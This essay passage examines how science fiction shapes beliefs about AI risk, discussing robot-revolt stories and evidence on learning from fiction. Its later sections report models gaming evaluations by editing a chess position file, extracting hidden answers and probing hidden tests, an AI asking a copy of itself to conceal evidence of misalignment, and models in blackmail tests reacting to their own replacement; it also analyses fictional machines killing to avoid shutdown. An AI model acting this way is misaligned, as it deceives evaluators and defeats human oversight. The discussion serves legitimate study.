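A story's argument is easier to assess when the author lists its steps. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom sets out eleven links by which competition among uploads and other machine intelligences might eliminate much of what humans value. He calls the result "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" and says it is not a rigorous proof. It would be unfair to treat the links as eleven events with a 90% chance each, and so a joint probability of 31%, because one link only distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted" and another notes that human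 generations are long. Readers can see which links are guesses and argue about those, whereas in a novel they would have to find the links first.

### What readers take from stories

Psychologists have tested part of what Yudkowsky says about readers. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, answered general knowledge questions. In such tests, people answer better after reading stories with correct facts. When the stories contain errors, people often repeat them, even though they know they have been reading fiction. Some will say that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, though people repeat such obvious errors less often than errors about obscure facts.

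Warning readers that a story contains errors does little to stop them from learning those errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to make readers less suggestible. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary for a blog on the psychology of fiction, neither warning readers nor making the stories easier to read was enough. Readers picked up fewer errors when they were asked to check for one after every sentence, but they still later repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

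Knowing the right answer beforehand offers surprisingly little protection against being misled by a story. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) first tested what people knew and how sure they were of it. The stories then misled them as much about facts they had known as about facts they had not, even when they had first answered with the highest level of confidence.

None of this shows that fiction is worse than other sources of error. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons to expect that fiction misleads readers more than other sources do, and reasons to expect that it misleads them less. Readers absorbed in a story may stop drawing on what they know and so miss its mistakes. But they may also pay so much attention to the characters that they barely notice a fact about a capital city.

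The experiments also concern small facts that anyone can look up, while Yudkowsky is worried about beliefs concerning machines that nobody has built. People who absorb a wrong capital from a story probably also absorb its assumptions about robots, which they can't look up. But this is an extrapolation, because readers miss a false capital when they aren't thinking about it, whereas the robot is the subject of the film and people often argue about it afterward.

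Surveys come closer to the subject, though they reveal less about causes. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, reviewed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope for a life free of work comes with the fear of becoming redundant. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, then asked about all eight in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British public. They called one of the fears "Uprising", and 44% of respondents who had heard of AI recognised it from the media or from conversation. On a ten-point scale of likelihood, 30% gave it one of the top three scores and 16% one of the bottom three. More people were concerned about it (45%) than excited (7%).

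The survey's wording makes it hard to attribute these figures to films like *The Terminator*. Respondents saw the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us," which does not mention a revolt. A person could agree with it after reading about chess programs. When asked to describe AI to a friend in their own words, a quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. They named only films and television series, most often *A.I.*, which had six mentions. Cave and colleagues say that there were too few mentions of fiction to support any conclusion about its influence. They also report that more men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of the Uprising idea, and suggest that this may be because science fiction has long courted adolescent boys. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not ask what anyone had read or watched.

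*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans, on the grounds that people struggle to express their views of something so complicated in an ordinary questionnaire. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in several countries, including France, India and Japan, about AI weapons and popular culture. Respondents were unsure and poorly informed about the technology, leaned towards a negative view of it, and mostly wanted regulation. To show that fiction causes such views, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch different films and question them months later.

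### Fiction as thought experiment

Several philosophers have defended the idea that readers learn from fiction, and their best argument is that sensible readers do not treat a novel as a report. Catherine Elgin regards works of fiction as extended thought experiments. A chemist purifies a sample until it is unlike anything in nature to show one of its properties clearly, and nobody considers this faking. On Elgin's view, a novelist similarly arranges people and events so that readers can see something they would miss in ordinary life.

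But the chemist's sample can still surprise her, and it is less obvious how anyone could learn about the world from an invented case. One answer, which David Davies has explored, is that a well-made story gets readers to use knowledge they have never put into words, such as how people behave when they are afraid of losing their jobs. They learn something without receiving new data, much as a person may realise that her own marriage is unhappy only when a friend describes a similar one.

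Philosophers' thought experiments are usually a paragraph long and have little or no plot. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argue that speculative fiction can do better, because its length, emotional force and even seemingly irrelevant details help readers appreciate what an idea would involve. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who also writes science fiction, sees the bare example and the full story as close together on a continuum.

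De Cruz and De Smedt thus value the features that Yudkowsky distrusts, but they disagree with him less than it seems, because they are interested in different questions. A detailed novel about farming can help a couple from the city decide whether they would like the life, but it can't help them predict whether the crop will fail next year. The more detail the author gives about a crop failure, the less likely one is to happen exactly that way. Whether Yudkowsky's criticism succeeds therefore depends on what a reader is using the story for.

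### Four uses of a story

The least demanding use of a story is to suggest a hypothesis. Someone who finishes "Crystal Nights" may wonder for the first time whether the makers of an artificial brain could inspect every part of it and still not follow its thoughts. It doesn't matter that the idea came from a story, provided that the reader then looks for evidence elsewhere, so this use avoids the fallacy. Yudkowsky's point about framing still applies, since people who get all their hypotheses from films will consider only those that can be filmed. They can deal with this by also getting ideas from accident reports and textbooks.

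Readers can also use a story as a counterexample to the claim that something could never happen. Whether this works depends on why the thing is thought to be impossible. Suppose someone says that a creature grateful for its existence must want whatever its creator wants. This is a claim about what gratitude involves, and one coherent description of a grateful creature with plans of its own refutes it, even if the creature is imaginary and wildly improbable. Readers do have to check that the description is coherent, because audiences readily accept time-travel plots that contradict themselves.

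If he says instead that no program could ever escape from a computer in a locked basement, he is making a claim about engineering and physics. A writer cannot refute that claim by describing an escape, because the writer also invented the basement and the laws of nature. The Phites' departure into a universe of their own is therefore not evidence against it.

Invented cases are most reliable when readers use them to test a moral intuition. Readers can decide whether it would be wrong to starve creatures that can grieve without knowing whether such creatures exist. Their conclusion is conditional, so it leaves open whether any real program can grieve. A writer can also slant the case by making the victims charming or their tormentor ridiculous, but readers can correct for much of this by changing a detail and judging again. If they object to Daniel's famines only when the victims have learned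 to talk, they have discovered something about their own principles that they may not like.

Fiction fails as a forecast for the reasons Yudkowsky and Bostrom give. Writers choose events for effect, put no probabilities on them, and add details that make the whole story less likely. As a prediction, a story deserves only the modest weight that an informed author's opinion would have had anyway. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which argue that their steps are plausible, are better forecasts to the extent that the arguments are good, but the probabilities of the steps still multiply, so the whole scenario is less likely than any one step.

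In practice, people accept a film as a picture of what might happen and later remember it as a sort of precedent. Yudkowsky points out that audiences did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. Yet some of them answer a remark about clever AI by asking whether it didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling an incident on another planet. The experiments with false facts make this easier to believe, since knowing that they were reading fiction did not help those readers much either.

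### When the author controls the outcome

An obvious objection even to the more modest uses is that an author chooses how the story turns out, while a scientist who runs an experiment may get a result she hates. A novel in which a woman prays and then wins the lottery is no evidence that prayer works, even though people do pray and do win lotteries.

The usual reply is that readers can judge whether the events an author chooses follow from what came before. They notice and complain when a cautious character does something stupid because the plot requires it, as several reviewers of "Crystal Nights" did about Daniel. Hard science fiction invites more of this checking than most kinds of writing because its premises are stated openly. The same goes for thought experiments, in which philosophers also stipulate the result and leave readers to object.

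This reply is good where readers have independent knowledge. They have spent their lives among employers, parents and rivals, so they can tell whether Daniel's excuses are the kind a person would make. But they have never met a creature that thinks millions of times faster than they do, so if they find Egan's description of how one behaves convincing, they may only be noticing that it resembles other stories. Good-story bias is most dangerous here because it corrupts the judgement readers need to catch the author cheating.

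One remedy is to restate the point without the story and see whether an argument remains. This test borrows from John Norton, a philosopher of science, who holds that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details added. Computer scientists could examine Lucien's claim about working out a language from brain anatomy without having heard of Sapphire, so it doesn't depend on Egan's control of the plot. The claim that the Phites would leave without hurting anyone on purpose has no support outside the story.

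Elgin would probably object that restating a story as an argument loses something, and she may be right about moral perception. Few people would learn as much about grief from a list of premises as from a story. But anyone who wants to use a story to draw a conclusion about what real machines will do should be able to write the argument down.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

In 2025 Yudkowsky himself was accused of generalizing from fictional evidence. He had published a dialogue of about 23,000 words between two intelligent machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose manner recalls the robot constructors of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Yudkowsky introduced it as best considered nonfiction with a fictional frame.

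Trapaucius seeded a planet with simple self-copying chemistry and later found "fleshlings" there, who hunt with bows and stone tools. He thinks they are harmless and offers what he calls impossibility theorems to prove it. One is that fleshlings could never refine uranium, because their bodies don't produce enough energy to crank a centrifuge. Klurl replies that a clever creature with weak arms would build something stronger to crank it. They also argue about whether the fleshlings would let their creator correct their goals. Trapaucius thinks a mind would naturally allow this. Klurl answers that there are vastly many other ways a mind could be, and that nothing in the fleshlings' history is strong enough to single out the one Trapaucius hopes for.

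The planet is Earth, so readers know from the start that Klurl is right about the centrifuges. When the machines arrive, humans have nuclear weapons, and a woman the machines kidnap for questioning misleads their lie detector.

One commenter on the LessWrong thread accused Yudkowsky of sleight of hand. Klurl focuses on sharpened stones when he might as well have picked spider webs or beaver dams, and treats the matter as urgent on very little evidence. He turns out to be right because the author already knew what happened on Earth. The commenter wrote a parody in which one character worries that a random device will display 8,888,888,888. His friend gives silly reasons why it won't, he refutes them, and then the device displays that number. Refuting a bad argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger, but the plot makes it look as if the worrier has done both.

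Another commenter defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl says only that Trapaucius has no right to rule things out, and doesn't claim to know what the fleshlings will do. Klurl's examples come from human history, so they are the one kind that isn't fictional. The defender also proposed that a story is fair if its events match how things usually turn out. A story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then manages to build a table passes this test, but the story about prayer and the lottery fails because most people who pray do not win. Applying the test requires already knowing how things usually turn out, which is what people disagree about with AI. The defender admitted that Klurl's lucky guesses might lead some readers to think such matters are more predictable than they are.

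The defence succeeds for the argument about centrifuges, because what Trapaucius says could never happen did happen in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky needed the robots only to make a familiar fact look surprising. Humans are also a real example of minds that need not want what the process that produced them would favour, so the dialogue counts against the view that obedience is automatic.

The story gives much less support to a confident prediction of disaster. Klurl justifies his haste by saying that nobody lives through a turn of the galaxy by taking occasional small risks, though he adds that calling this risk knowably small would be claiming to know too much. The critic pointed out that Yudkowsky has long rejected the idea that people should worry about AI because of a small chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is large, and on the defender's reading, Klurl's arguments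 are not meant to establish that. The plot does not fully support Klurl either. When humans are about to create a superintelligence, a device that Trapaucius had unknowingly buried in a mountain destroys all life on Earth, so the fleshlings were never a threat to the machines. One reader noticed that Trapaucius had been right to think that some filter kept his world safe, though he did not know what it was.

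Another commenter complained that Trapaucius is the wrong opponent. People who are hopeful about today's AI systems claim that a particular company's training has taught a particular model to follow instructions, using an idea of instruction-following the model had already picked up from human writing, and that this will hold up well enough to be useful. They seldom claim that obedience comes naturally to every mind. They may be wrong, but to show it Yudkowsky would have to explain where the training fails, and he can't do that with creatures whose maker left them alone for billions of years.

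## Why machines in fiction turn against their makers

A writer who wants a machine to turn on its makers has to give it a reason. The best-known stories use about five kinds of reasons, and each kind calls for different precautions.

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the makers should have done instead. If a machine rebels because of a grievance, they could have treated it better. If it applies a sensible instruction too broadly, they should have put limits on the instruction. If its instructions conflict, somebody should have checked them together, since each might have been harmless alone. If the makers chose a bad goal, they should have chosen a different one, because limits would only have delayed the trouble and they would not have liked the result even if the machine had succeeded. If the machine has interests of its own with a fair moral claim, engineering may not be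 the answer, since the makers may be the ones who ought to give way. The Phites, who want children, belong mostly to this last kind.

### Grievance

In the English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a factory on a remote island sells artificial workers for $150 each. Its manager, Domin, explains that their designer left out everything that did not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that the typist Sulla is a Robot, so Domin proposes to have Sulla cut open. Sulla does not object, and when Helena asks what would happen to her, Sulla answers that she would stop moving.

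Ten years later the Robots kill almost everyone on Earth, and the characters spend part of the last act arguing about why. Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, confesses that three years earlier he began secretly altering the Robots, chiefly their "irritability". Helena had asked him to give them souls, hoping that Robots more like people would understand people and be unable to hate them, but Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man.

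Busman, the business manager, asks how many Robots Gall altered. The answer is a few hundred, or about one in a million, which Busman thinks is too few to matter. He blames the total number of Robots instead. The company made as many as customers ordered, governments armed them, and they now outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of Gall's altered Robots, and Helena had put him in the library so that he could read everything. He resents taking orders from people who are weaker and less skilful than he is and who do nothing but talk, and he wants to be master over them. He hardly complains of cruelty, though the factory grinds up defective Robots in a stamping mill. After the massacre he tells the last man alive to "read history" and says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

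Gall's confession illustrates the step in the AI risk argument where makers fail to set or check a system's goals. He changed the product without telling his colleagues. Domin had noticed signs of trouble six months before the revolt and responded by ordering a gunboat. Busman's explanation holds up better than Gall's because it doesn't depend on what the Robots feel. People who have handed their farms, factories and armies to machines are in danger from a serious goal conflict with them, whatever its cause.

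Čapek's play distorts the argument by making hatred the main reason the robots revolt. Bostrom's pi calculator is dangerous without hating anyone, and readers who learn from the play that resentment is the danger may think they can stay safe by being kind to machines or by building machines that feel nothing. The robots also change too suddenly, since a small adjustment to the nerves turns a worker that doesn't mind being dissected into one with political ambitions and a heart that flutters.

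The Robots are poor planners, too. They kill everyone who might know how to make more Robots, but they spare Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands. Helena has burned the formula, Alquist can't reconstruct it, and the Robots expect to die out within twenty years. If they had reasoned about means and ends as Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to, they would have secured the formula before killing the scientists.

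Even the machines' drive to preserve themselves comes from their makers. Early in *R.U.R.*, Gall is making pain nerves for the Robots because they keep damaging themselves in the machinery. He wants to save the company money, much as Asimov's engineers build in self-protection to safeguard an expensive machine.

### An instruction carried out too broadly

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, 1947) describes a robot takeover in which nobody hates anybody. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, notices a new shop advertising humanoids built "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids do every job better than his own models and soon take over the town. Their inventor, an old man called Sledge, is Underhill's lodger. He designed them after a war on his own planet, to stop people from killing one another.

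The humanoids do exactly that, but they also stop people from driving or handling sharp tools. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, they soon forbid everything dangerous, exciting or new. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* reports that they perform brain surgery on people who find this hard to bear, and that the patients then lose the wish to rebel and forget they ever had it. In a passage that Galaxy Press reprints, a humanoid sees Underhill shuddering and asks whether he is unwell. He gasps that he has just discovered he is perfectly happy, and that the humanoid won't have to operate on him.

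Sledge's instruction names safety, which people want, but leaves out everything for which they would accept some risk. Most parents want their children to be safe and still let them climb trees. A machine built only to keep them safe will cut down the tree. It will also never finish its work, because some chance of harm always remains, just as Bostrom's agent can never be quite certain that it made exactly 32 paperclips.

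The story illustrates instrumental convergence as well as bad specification. Sledge tries to destroy the central machinery that controls the humanoids, but he distrusted people so much when he built it that he protected it against interference. Even without any fear of death, the humanoids have their own reason to stop him, because his success would leave nobody to carry out his instruction to guard people from harm.

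Troynovant compares the humanoids' motto with Asimov's Three Laws and finds the same basic points in both. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats the story as a good example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. The comparison reveals a problem with Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction and, read strictly, would authorize what the humanoids do.

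Williamson makes his story easier to tell. One centre runs all the humanoids and they never make mistakes, so people get no early failure to learn from. The humanoids also seem unable to infer that Sledge meant something milder. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that a model like Claude is good at writing the program a user had in mind from a rough outline in plain language, whereas older software was extremely rigid. The essay concludes that this rules out one of the catastrophes Bostrom imagined, in which an AI programmer maximises a user's formal criterion in a way nobody intended.

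That conclusion seems too strong. A language model would probably know that Sledge didn't want anyone's brain altered, but that knowledge helps only if the model acts on it. The humanoids may know it too. They notice at once that Underhill is unhappy, and treat his unhappiness as one more harm to remove.

### Instructions that conflict

Asimov wrote about the Three Laws largely by looking for ways they could go wrong. In his *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have just arrived on Mercury when they find they need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned. Donovan has tracked him by radio for two of those hours, during which Speedy circled the pool four times.

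When the men get near Speedy, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off. Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires Speedy to obey, pulls him only weakly towards the pool. Speedy is a new model, as expensive as a battleship, and the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in him, which makes him unusually averse to danger. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. The danger grows as he approaches, until his urge to protect himself exactly equals his urge to obey.

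A little algebra makes the trap clearer. Suppose the order pulls Speedy inwards with constant strength *a*, and the danger pushes him outwards with strength *b*/*r*, where *r* is his distance from the pool. (Asimov gives no formula, only a danger that increases as Speedy gets closer.) The two are equal when

*a* = *b*/*r*, so *r* = *b*/*a*.

If Speedy strays inside that distance, the push is stronger and drives him out. Outside it, the pull is stronger and draws him back, so he stays on a circle around the pool. An order twice as forceful would halve the radius, and a robot twice as timid would double it. The balance explains why he keeps his distance but not why he runs laps instead of standing still. Powell says only that conflict has thrown half of Speedy's brain out of order and left him in a state like drunkenness.

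As Powell recites them, the Laws don't allow any of this. They rank obeying orders strictly above self-protection, so Speedy would walk into the gas and fetch the selenium, or fall apart trying. But the Laws that people quote are a summary of how the machine usually behaves. His makers built the ranking out of electrical potentials of different strengths, so a very strong lower rule can match a very weak higher one.

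Donovan proposes increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so they have two older robots throw jars of it behind Speedy. He retreats from the gas towards the men, and they think he is free, but as it drifts away he returns to his circle. The gas had increased *b* in the formula for a few minutes. Powell realises that working with those two Laws can only move the point of balance, and that they have wasted hours.

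He then walks out into the sunlight, which will kill him within about twenty minutes, and calls for help. The First Law is far stronger than the other two, so Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Later Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he returns in 42 minutes.

When a robot weighs its rules against each other, the result can be a compromise that serves nobody. Speedy's circle keeps him out of the worst of the gas but not all of it, so he slowly corrodes without bringing back any selenium. The weights can also combine in ways nobody planned. The manufacturer had a good reason to make an expensive robot cautious, and Donovan had no reason to give a routine order forcefully. Reviewing either decision on its own would not have revealed a mistake.

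A strict ranking avoids the stalemate, but it lets the top rule override the others without limit. In the same scene, Asimov has one of the old robots, which is not supposed to move without a rider, set off by itself to rescue Powell, who can't stop it by ordering it to stay away. Powell survives because the First Law outranks everything else, and Underhill's town suffers for much the same reason. Anyone who gives a machine several rules has to trade off the risk of stalemate against the risk of one rule overriding the rest, and "Runaround" shows well why that choice is hard. The goal conflict in the story is mild, because Speedy never plans anything against the men.

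In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew. Stanley Kubrick's film hardly explains why, but Arthur C. Clarke does in the accompanying novel and again in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's makers designed him to pass on information without distortion or concealment, but officials then ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. Under the strain, he reports a nonexistent fault in the antenna that links the ship to Earth. The astronauts begin to doubt him, and he discovers that they may disconnect him. In the film he learns this by reading their lips, much as the models in the blackmail tests of 2025 learned about their own replacement by reading e-mails.

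Speedy gets stuck because he can only move nearer to the pool or farther from it. HAL has more options, and killing the crew satisfies both of his orders, because he can finish the mission alone and has nobody left to deceive. Greater intelligence makes a stalemate less likely, but it doesn't make contradictory instructions safer, because the machine may instead find a solution that nobody thought to forbid.

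Clarke's explanation of HAL's murders illustrates the failure to specify goals and, once HAL faces disconnection, how almost any agent has a reason to keep operating. It is less convincing as psychology, because Clarke gives HAL something like a nervous breakdown over having to lie, and the murders would make at least as much sense if HAL had stayed calm.

### A bad target

In 2012, a writer known as Iceman published the novella "Friendship Is Optimal" on a *My Little Pony* fan fiction website. In the story, Hanna, who runs a games company, fears that someone careless will soon build a superintelligence, so she hurries to build a safer one first. She names it CelestAI and puts it in charge of an official *My Little Pony* game. CelestAI's goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies.

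CelestAI fully achieves this goal. It needs people's consent before it copies their minds into the game, so it becomes extremely good at getting them to agree. They leave their bodies behind and live as ponies. It studies what each of them values and creates suitable companions, who are full persons. Eventually it takes apart the Earth, and then much of the universe, to make computers for more ponies. Most of the people inside are happy, and some readers have found the place attractive.

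Williamson's humanoids take a sensible aim too far. Ponies make no sense as an aim for the universe, and Hanna included them only because she was making a game. Even if CelestAI judged perfectly how much to protect people, it would still turn them into ponies. The story illustrates orthogonality better than any other here, because CelestAI understands people better than they understand themselves and still never questions the ponies. Its drive to acquire matter illustrates instrumental convergence, since more computers can support more satisfied residents.

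Roger Williams's online novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in the 1990s, is similar, but its computer starts with a better goal. Prime Intellect follows the Three Laws, learns to rewrite physical reality, and makes it impossible for anyone to die. Some people get so bored that they arrange gruesome temporary deaths for themselves. The computer is applying the First Law with unlimited power, so its failure is closer to the humanoids' than to CelestAI's. Prime Intellect and CelestAI both eliminate alien life because their rules protect only humans. Their makers had never met an alien, so they had no occasion to test their definition of a human.

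Both authors simplify by giving one machine a single short goal and letting it win almost at once. Iceman later rejected his own story as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he complains that rationalists failed to notice when reality falsified their predictions. Yudkowsky's early essays had inspired a scene about an AI that studied pictures of smiling people and drew the most limited conclusion about what humans want. But Iceman writes that a model like GPT only predicts the next word based on its training data. It has no component that lists plans and picks the one that scores highest on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome.

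This is a fair objection to reading CelestAI as a blueprint, but it describes only the first stage of training a language model. Developers now add a stage in which they reward the model for completing tasks, usually with a program or another model checking whether it has. This can train the model toward a bad target that nobody wrote down. A model rewarded for passing the checks may learn to pass them without completing the tasks, like the call-centre staff who learned to hang up on difficult customers.

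### The score and the task

There is recent evidence of this. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told several models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them altered the file that recorded the position instead of finding better moves. A year later, this kind of behavior was serious enough to spoil a measurement.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

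GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it packed its intermediate submissions with code designed to reveal the hidden tests it would have to pass. The estimate then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

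| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The last figure is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

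When a model uses a method that the task forbids, its behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes skill at grasping what people mean, but that skill did not prevent the behaviour. To that extent, CelestAI is a better guide than a literal-minded genie, since it knows perfectly well what people would have preferred. The resemblance ends there, because GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to get a better result on a coding task, and METR did not think its abilities went significantly beyond those of other leading models. The test also does not show how often the model cheats in ordinary use, and METR believes that the wording of its prompts and instructions can change the rate. However, such behaviour does not always stay inside the test. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

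METR was partly reassured because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI found and reported some incidents itself. In one kind, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This record suggests to METR that OpenAI would also have caught something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

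A model's visible behaviour can't establish its goals if open cheating is reassuring and a clean record may be alarming. METR reaches roughly this conclusion and thinks that answering the question requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve METR's report, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Interests with a fair moral claim

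In the stories so far, the fault lay with a machine or its instructions. Fault is harder to find in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). The company Blue Gamma sells digients, small software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn slowly from experience, as children do. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains them. When customers lose interest and the company closes, she keeps a digient called Jax, and her colleague Derek keeps two, Marco and Polo.

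Over the following years the digients make friends, study, and form views about their future. Then their virtual world empties as everyone moves to a newer one, and the remaining owners can't afford to have the digients converted to run there. Ana pitches the digients to a firm working towards superhuman AI, but the firm wants something that responds like a person but to which it would owe nothing, and she can't supply that.

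Another firm, Binary Desire, makes sexual companions. It offers to pay for the conversion if it can copy the digients and adjust the copies to love their buyers. Ana is horrified. Marco is willing, and thinks he should be free to choose even if he is making a mistake. Derek lets the firm copy Marco, partly to spare Ana a sacrifice of her own.

Blue Gamma wanted creatures that would be lovable and would learn, and it succeeded, so the conflict doesn't come from anyone in the story specifying the wrong goal. It arises because what the creatures learn gives them interests that outlast the company's. Marco also differs from Radius, who wants to rule people because he despises them. Marco wants a say in his own life and somewhere to live it, and people could grant him both without giving up much.

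The three-step argument assumes that the makers' aims should prevail, and Chiang's story makes this hard to accept. Binary Desire's adjusted copies would be very well aligned in the ordinary sense, because they would want exactly what their makers intended. Changing what one party wants ends a goal conflict, but the humanoids ended their conflict with Underhill's neighbours this way, and few readers approve of that.

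The story is much less useful for thinking about danger. The digients are weak, few and endearing, and readers watch them grow up for years. If Marco could take over the company's servers, his moral claim would be just as good, but he would be far more frightening. Chiang also asks readers to grant that digients have feelings, as Egan does with the Phites, and readers who refuse will see a story about people who grew too fond of old software.

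### Machines with human motives

Critics often accuse robot stories of anthropomorphism, which means giving human traits to things that lack them. Yudkowsky's example is the old magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist finds her attractive and assumes that a monster would too. A writer who gives a robot resentment or a lust for power may be making the same mistake, since these feelings came from human evolution, which no machine went through.

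This objection applies most strongly to *R.U.R.*, whose plot depends almost entirely on hatred and ambition. Clarke could have dropped HAL's breakdown and kept his plot. The humanoids and CelestAI need no human feelings, which is one reason they have aged well. Chiang's digients do have human motives, but most of his novella shows people working for years to instil them.

Language models have since made the objection less decisive. Developers train them on a huge amount of human writing, and a model has to represent, in some form, what an angry person wants in order to predict the next line of a quarrel. Human wants evolved without any such training text, so evolution is a poor guide to how strange a trained model's motives will be. A machine that behaves like a resentful servant is less far-fetched if its training text describes thousands of them. Čapek came oddly close to this idea with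 Radius, who read everything in the library and took his politics from history.

The reply means that critics can no longer dismiss a robot with human motives merely because it is a machine; they have to look at how its makers trained it. It doesn't show whether a machine trained on human writing will be safe or dangerous. Human writing contains kindness and loyalty as well as revenge, and a model may represent a motive without having it, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

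*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that this may matter less than it seems. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with strange drives, and that disaster will follow. The essay accepts that the worry is serious, above all for systems that care about distant results and pursue them as hard as they can. Even a small flaw could be a problem in such a system, and human-like motives would have flaws too. But the essay argues that nobody needs to build systems of that kind, and that AIs of intermediate ability are less of a concern. CelestAI, which has plans for the whole universe, is a pure example of the dangerous kind, unlike Speedy, who only wants to fetch some selenium without being destroyed.

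Developers may not stop short of such systems, since customers pay for agents that can pursue a goal for days without help. The cheating that METR found doesn't show which kind of motive these agents have. The model could have picked it up from people, since students cheat on tests too. But a system with no human motives that had earned rewards for passing tests would also cheat.

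## Minds that think faster than their makers

Makers have a better chance of stopping a machine, whatever its goals, if they can think as fast as it does. Daniel Cliff can't think as fast as the Phites, nor can the masters in Vinge's thought experiment match their prisoner. But speed is only one way to surpass a human mind, and it helps less when the faster mind has to wait for something slow.

### Faster, more, or better

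Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence, as Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes it, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, compares the three to the options of a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

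Early in "Crystal Nights", Julie runs a test that can distinguish one fast processor from many ordinary ones. Daniel's machine scores so high that she guesses the building is full of linked processors. She then tries programs whose steps must run one after another, on which a thousand ordinary processors would do no better than one. The score doesn't drop, so she knows the machine has a single, very fast processor.

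Someone who thinks ten times faster should find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time will find it only a little sooner. A fast mind can do the work of a group by doing each member's job in turn, but a group can't match its speed when each step depends on the last. Groups do have the advantage that their members know different things.

A commenter on the reading-group notes doubted that adding researchers helps much. He estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold, while the number of significant advances per scientist fell about as steeply, so the total number of advances stayed flat. But he counted the advances from four published lists, and such lists may have room for only so many great discoveries per generation. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom thick),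 blamed the decline in advances per scientist on the problems getting harder. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, and each one after that was much harder. This commenter also asked whether anyone believed that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its present pace. That is a good question, but a million copies of one researcher would still probably achieve much less than a million times as much.

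Bostrom guessed in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that better designs and learning methods might matter more than speed, though they are harder to predict. Julie would probably agree. When Daniel boasts that he wrote a maze-solving program at twelve, she says that in half a day she could design a maze that would defeat it even on his crystal. If every new junction doubles the number of routes to check, a program that runs a million times faster handles only about twenty more junctions, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. A cleverer program might spot a pattern and skip most of the routes.

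The three advantages can also lead to one another. A fast mind may spend its extra time working out how to become a better one, as the Phites do.

### What a million to one means

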